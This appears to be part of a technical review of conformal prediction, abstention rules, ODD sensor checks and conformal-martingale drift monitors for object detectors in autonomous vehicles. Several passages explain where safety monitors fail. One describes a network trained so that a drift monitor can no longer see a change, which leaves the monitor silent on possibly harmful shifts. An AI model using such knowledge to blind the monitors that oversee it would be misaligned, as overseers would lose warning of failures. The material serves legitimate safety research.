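Engineers can restore the guarantee by applying the refusal rule to the calibration data too. Suppose the rule accepts 900 of 1,000 calibration boxes. For one edge and a 90% target, the margin is the 811th smallest of the 900 accepted residuals, because 901 × 0.9 = 810.9, which rounds up to 811. If the rule was fixed beforehand and is applied to each input separately, the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case are still exchangeable. By the rank argument, coverage on accepted inputs is therefore at least 90%.

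The argument fails if the engineers instead try many refusal thresholds on the same calibration data and keep the one with the narrowest margin, because those data influenced the rule and the new case did not. It also fails if the decision on one input depends on the others. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) reports that its own method and an earlier one both lose their guarantee under some selection rules, such as picking the case with the largest predicted value.

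*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates two thresholds together, one that determines which inputs the system accepts and one that determines the size of the prediction set for each accepted input. It searches for the pair that gives the smallest sets while meeting targets for both the risk and the acceptance rate, which this literature often calls "coverage". *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the refusal rule and the intervals at the same time, and leaves conformal calibration on the accepted inputs as an extension.

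Another idea is to apply conformal risk control (CRC) to a loss that penalises both errors and refusals. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this as a formal bridge between the two fields. However, ordinary CRC requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and the penalty for refusals does rise.

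All these methods control only what happens on ID inputs, so coverage on any foggy images that the refusal rule accepts is still unknown.

### Refusing large prediction sets

A system can also use the conformal output to decide whether to abstain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a scheme in which the user sets a maximum size for a prediction set, and the system abstains if the set is larger than that or empty. For boxes, the equivalent would be a maximum margin.

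This assumes that sets grow on inputs the model cannot handle. The giraffe is a counterexample, because a detector that gives "horse" a probability of 0.96 would normally produce a set containing only "horse", which looks ideal. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the average set barely grew while coverage fell sharply. A set too large to act on is a good reason to refuse, but a small set is not evidence that the input is familiar.

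Empty sets are an even less reliable signal because they depend on the coverage target. Suppose a model gives an object probabilities of 0.45 for "bus" and 0.35 for "truck". If a label needs a probability of at least 0.5 to be included, the set is empty and the system abstains. A stricter coverage target might lower the cut-off to 0.3, and the set would then contain both labels. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of whether face photographs meet an international standard, reports that its conformal methods abstained less often as the coverage target became stricter, because empty sets disappeared.

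### The dual-threshold method

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, set one threshold for the prediction set and another for abstention. They present the method as a way to combine guaranteed coverage with principled refusal in autonomous systems. They tested it on classifiers, not object detectors, using photographs (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and 3D shapes (ModelNet40) with artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur added at five levels.

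The threshold for the prediction set comes from the usual conformal calculation, with −log of the true label's probability as the score. The abstention threshold maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the calibration set. A true positive is an abstention on an input where the system should abstain, but the paper never defines those inputs. They might be the ones the classifier gets wrong, or the ones with heavy corruption. The abstention threshold therefore depends on an unstated choice of examples, and the conformal guarantee does not apply to it.

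The abstention rule is also unclear. The system abstains if −log p(y) exceeds a threshold, where y is the true label during calibration, but a deployed system does not know the true label. If it uses the predicted label instead, the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold and would probably accept the giraffe. If the tests used the true label, the reported AUROC of up to 99.5% is far too optimistic, because the score was calculated from the correct answer.

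The results do not show that the guarantee holds under corruption either. The target was 90% coverage. According to the text, coverage for 3D shapes stayed above 84.5%, but the detailed results show 75% in the heaviest rain and 70% in the heaviest fog. Between the fourth and fifth levels of fog, coverage fell from 81% to 70%. The abstention rate also fell, from 37.5% to 24.5%, when it should have risen if the system recognised its own failures.

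On ImageNet, the system refused about half of the images even at the mildest level of corruption. The published refusal rates cover only corrupted images. Coverage on accepted inputs is also unknown, because the paper's formula for coverage includes every input, even refused ones. *Selective Prediction Intervals* lists the method among those that calibrate on accepted inputs, but the formula for the set threshold uses the whole calibration set.

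### Labelled examples of a hazard

If engineers have labelled examples of a specific hazard, they can bound how often the detector wrongly accepts images with that hazard by reversing the conformal test. With fog, for example, they use foggy images as the reference set and accept a new image only if it looks clearer than almost all of them.

In the example from the opening section, the five foggy images had suspicion scores of 35, 50, 60, 80 and 90. Suppose the monitor accepts only images that score below 35. By the rank argument, a new foggy image from the same source has a one-in-six chance of scoring lowest of the six, so the false acceptance rate for fog is at most 17%. The monitor still accepts 18 of the 20 ordinary images. Lowering the limit to 5% would require at least 19 foggy images, and lowering it to 1% would require at least 99.

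With separate references for clear and foggy images, the system can build a conformal set of plausible conditions. The system accepts the image if the set contains only "clear". If the set contains both conditions, the evidence is ambiguous, and the system must refuse the image to maintain the bound for fog.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* takes this approach, calibrating separately for photographs that meet a requirement and photographs that violate it. Conventional abstention rules, tuned on the calibration data to refuse about 10% of cases, did as well or better on false positives at similar refusal rates. But the tuning did not control their coverage of violations, whereas the conformal method's coverage followed the chosen target. Calibrating each class separately gives control over a specific type of error, but the study does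 not report better average performance.

The bound for fog requires new foggy images to be exchangeable with the old ones, so examples of light fog from one camera would not support a claim about dense fog or another camera. The bound also does not cover anything engineers left off the list. A monitor with excellent limits for fog, snow and deer could still accept every image of a camel.

### Separate sensors for the operational design domain

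A system can check some limits of its operational design domain (ODD) without relying on the image. A satellite receiver can determine whether the car is in the permitted area, and a dedicated instrument can measure visibility.

Suppose the ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres, and the instrument is accurate to within 20 metres at least 99% of the time at any visibility. The system refuses to operate when the reading is below 220 metres. If the true visibility is under 200 metres, the system can accept only if the instrument reads more than 20 metres too high, which happens at most 1% of the time. This bound on false acceptance holds regardless of how the fog looks to the camera.

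The bound depends on the instrument working as specified and on the system interpreting its readings correctly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit. Because 30 degrees is hot in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit, such an error could make a check for icy roads fail.

Sensors also cannot measure many conditions, such as whether every object ahead belongs to a known class. Even inside the ODD, the detector can be wrong, as the runway experiment showed.

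Hodge and colleagues treat monitoring as part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety guarantees may not hold outside the ODD, so the case needs evidence that the system will detect when it leaves the ODD and a plan for what it should do then.

### Watching a stream of images

A single foggy image may look only slightly unusual, but a long run of such images is strong evidence of a change. Conformal martingales accumulate this evidence. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) compares the method to a gambler betting against the hypothesis that all the data come from one unchanging source.

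Each new image gets a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and might multiply it by 1.5 − p after each image. A p-value of 0.5 leaves the wealth unchanged, 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

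By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the system raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long it runs. If fog gives every image a p-value of 0.1, each image multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so the alarm comes after nine images, when the wealth is about 20.7.

The original version adds each new image to the reference data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that this can hide a change, because the foggy images soon become part of the reference data and later ones look normal. Liu and colleagues use a fixed reference set instead. To allow for its imperfections, they deduct a small amount from every bet, and the amount depends on how accurately the set represents the known data.

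The method was tested on ImageNet photographs with a score that measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. After 8,000 clean images, the stream switched to severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay before an alarm was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a fixed reference set. The newer method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images.

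The delay grows slowly with the length of the normal period before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In their method, the wealth starts at 1 and can at most double with each image, so an alarm takes at least five images. That is fast enough for a lens that is gradually getting dirty, but a deer may cross the road before the monitor has enough images to raise an alarm.

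A short detection delay is proven only for changes that move the mean p-value away from 0.5 by more than the margin allowed for sampling error in the reference images. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% chance that they are unrepresentative, this margin is about 0.043, so the score must separate new from old images with an AUROC above roughly 54%. This is a low requirement compared with judging single images, but some changes will not meet it. For example, if fog gave every image an average score, the mean p-value would stay at 0.5 and the test could not be expected to detect the fog.

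Majumdar's work shows that whether a conformal martingale detects a change depends heavily on the features it uses. In a simulated robot task, the colour of the table changed slightly during training, and the martingale quickly detected this from the raw images. Majumdar then trained the robot's network to produce features in which the martingale could no longer detect the change, and the robot performed better with new colours. If a martingale raises no alarm, therefore, the change may be harmless to the model, or the score may be unable to reveal a harmful change.

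The false alarm guarantee assumes independent images from one distribution. Driving breaks this assumption because neighbouring video frames are similar, and an ordinary drive may pass from daylight into night without leaving the validated conditions. If the system used one image every three seconds, as the railway study did, 51 images would take about two and a half minutes. *WATCH* (2025) extends the approach with weighted p-values for monitoring deployed AI models.

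### What to report

Developers need to report false acceptance separately for each named condition, at the threshold the system will use, so that readers can judge whether the detector can refuse the right inputs. An average over fog, sandstorms and unknown animals depends on how many examples of each the developers collected. They should also report the number of independent recordings. If the monitor refuses all of 59 foggy recordings, they can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 5% of such recordings. To lower that limit to 1%, the monitor would have to refuse all of 299 recordings.

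False rejection also needs separate figures within the validated conditions, for instance for empty roads, dusk and small objects.

Evaluations should measure coverage on the inputs the system accepts, with the refusal rule active during both calibration and testing. They should also state how many objects had no box.

The penalty for refusing determines whether the monitor is worth using. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes Chow's rule, under which a system refuses when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a fixed penalty for refusing. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever the probability of error is above 10%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so a system using it would also accept the giraffe.

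Under the same ratio, each false acceptance among the thousand boxes above carries a penalty of 10 units, each mistaken refusal 1 and each correct refusal 0. The monitor then reduces the total penalty from 1,000 units to about 412. If only 5 boxes in 1,000 are unknown, it raises the total from 50 units to about 68. The monitor breaks even at about 8 unknown boxes per 1,000. This threshold would be lower for a robot that can stop safely and wait, and higher for a car that has to brake in fast traffic.
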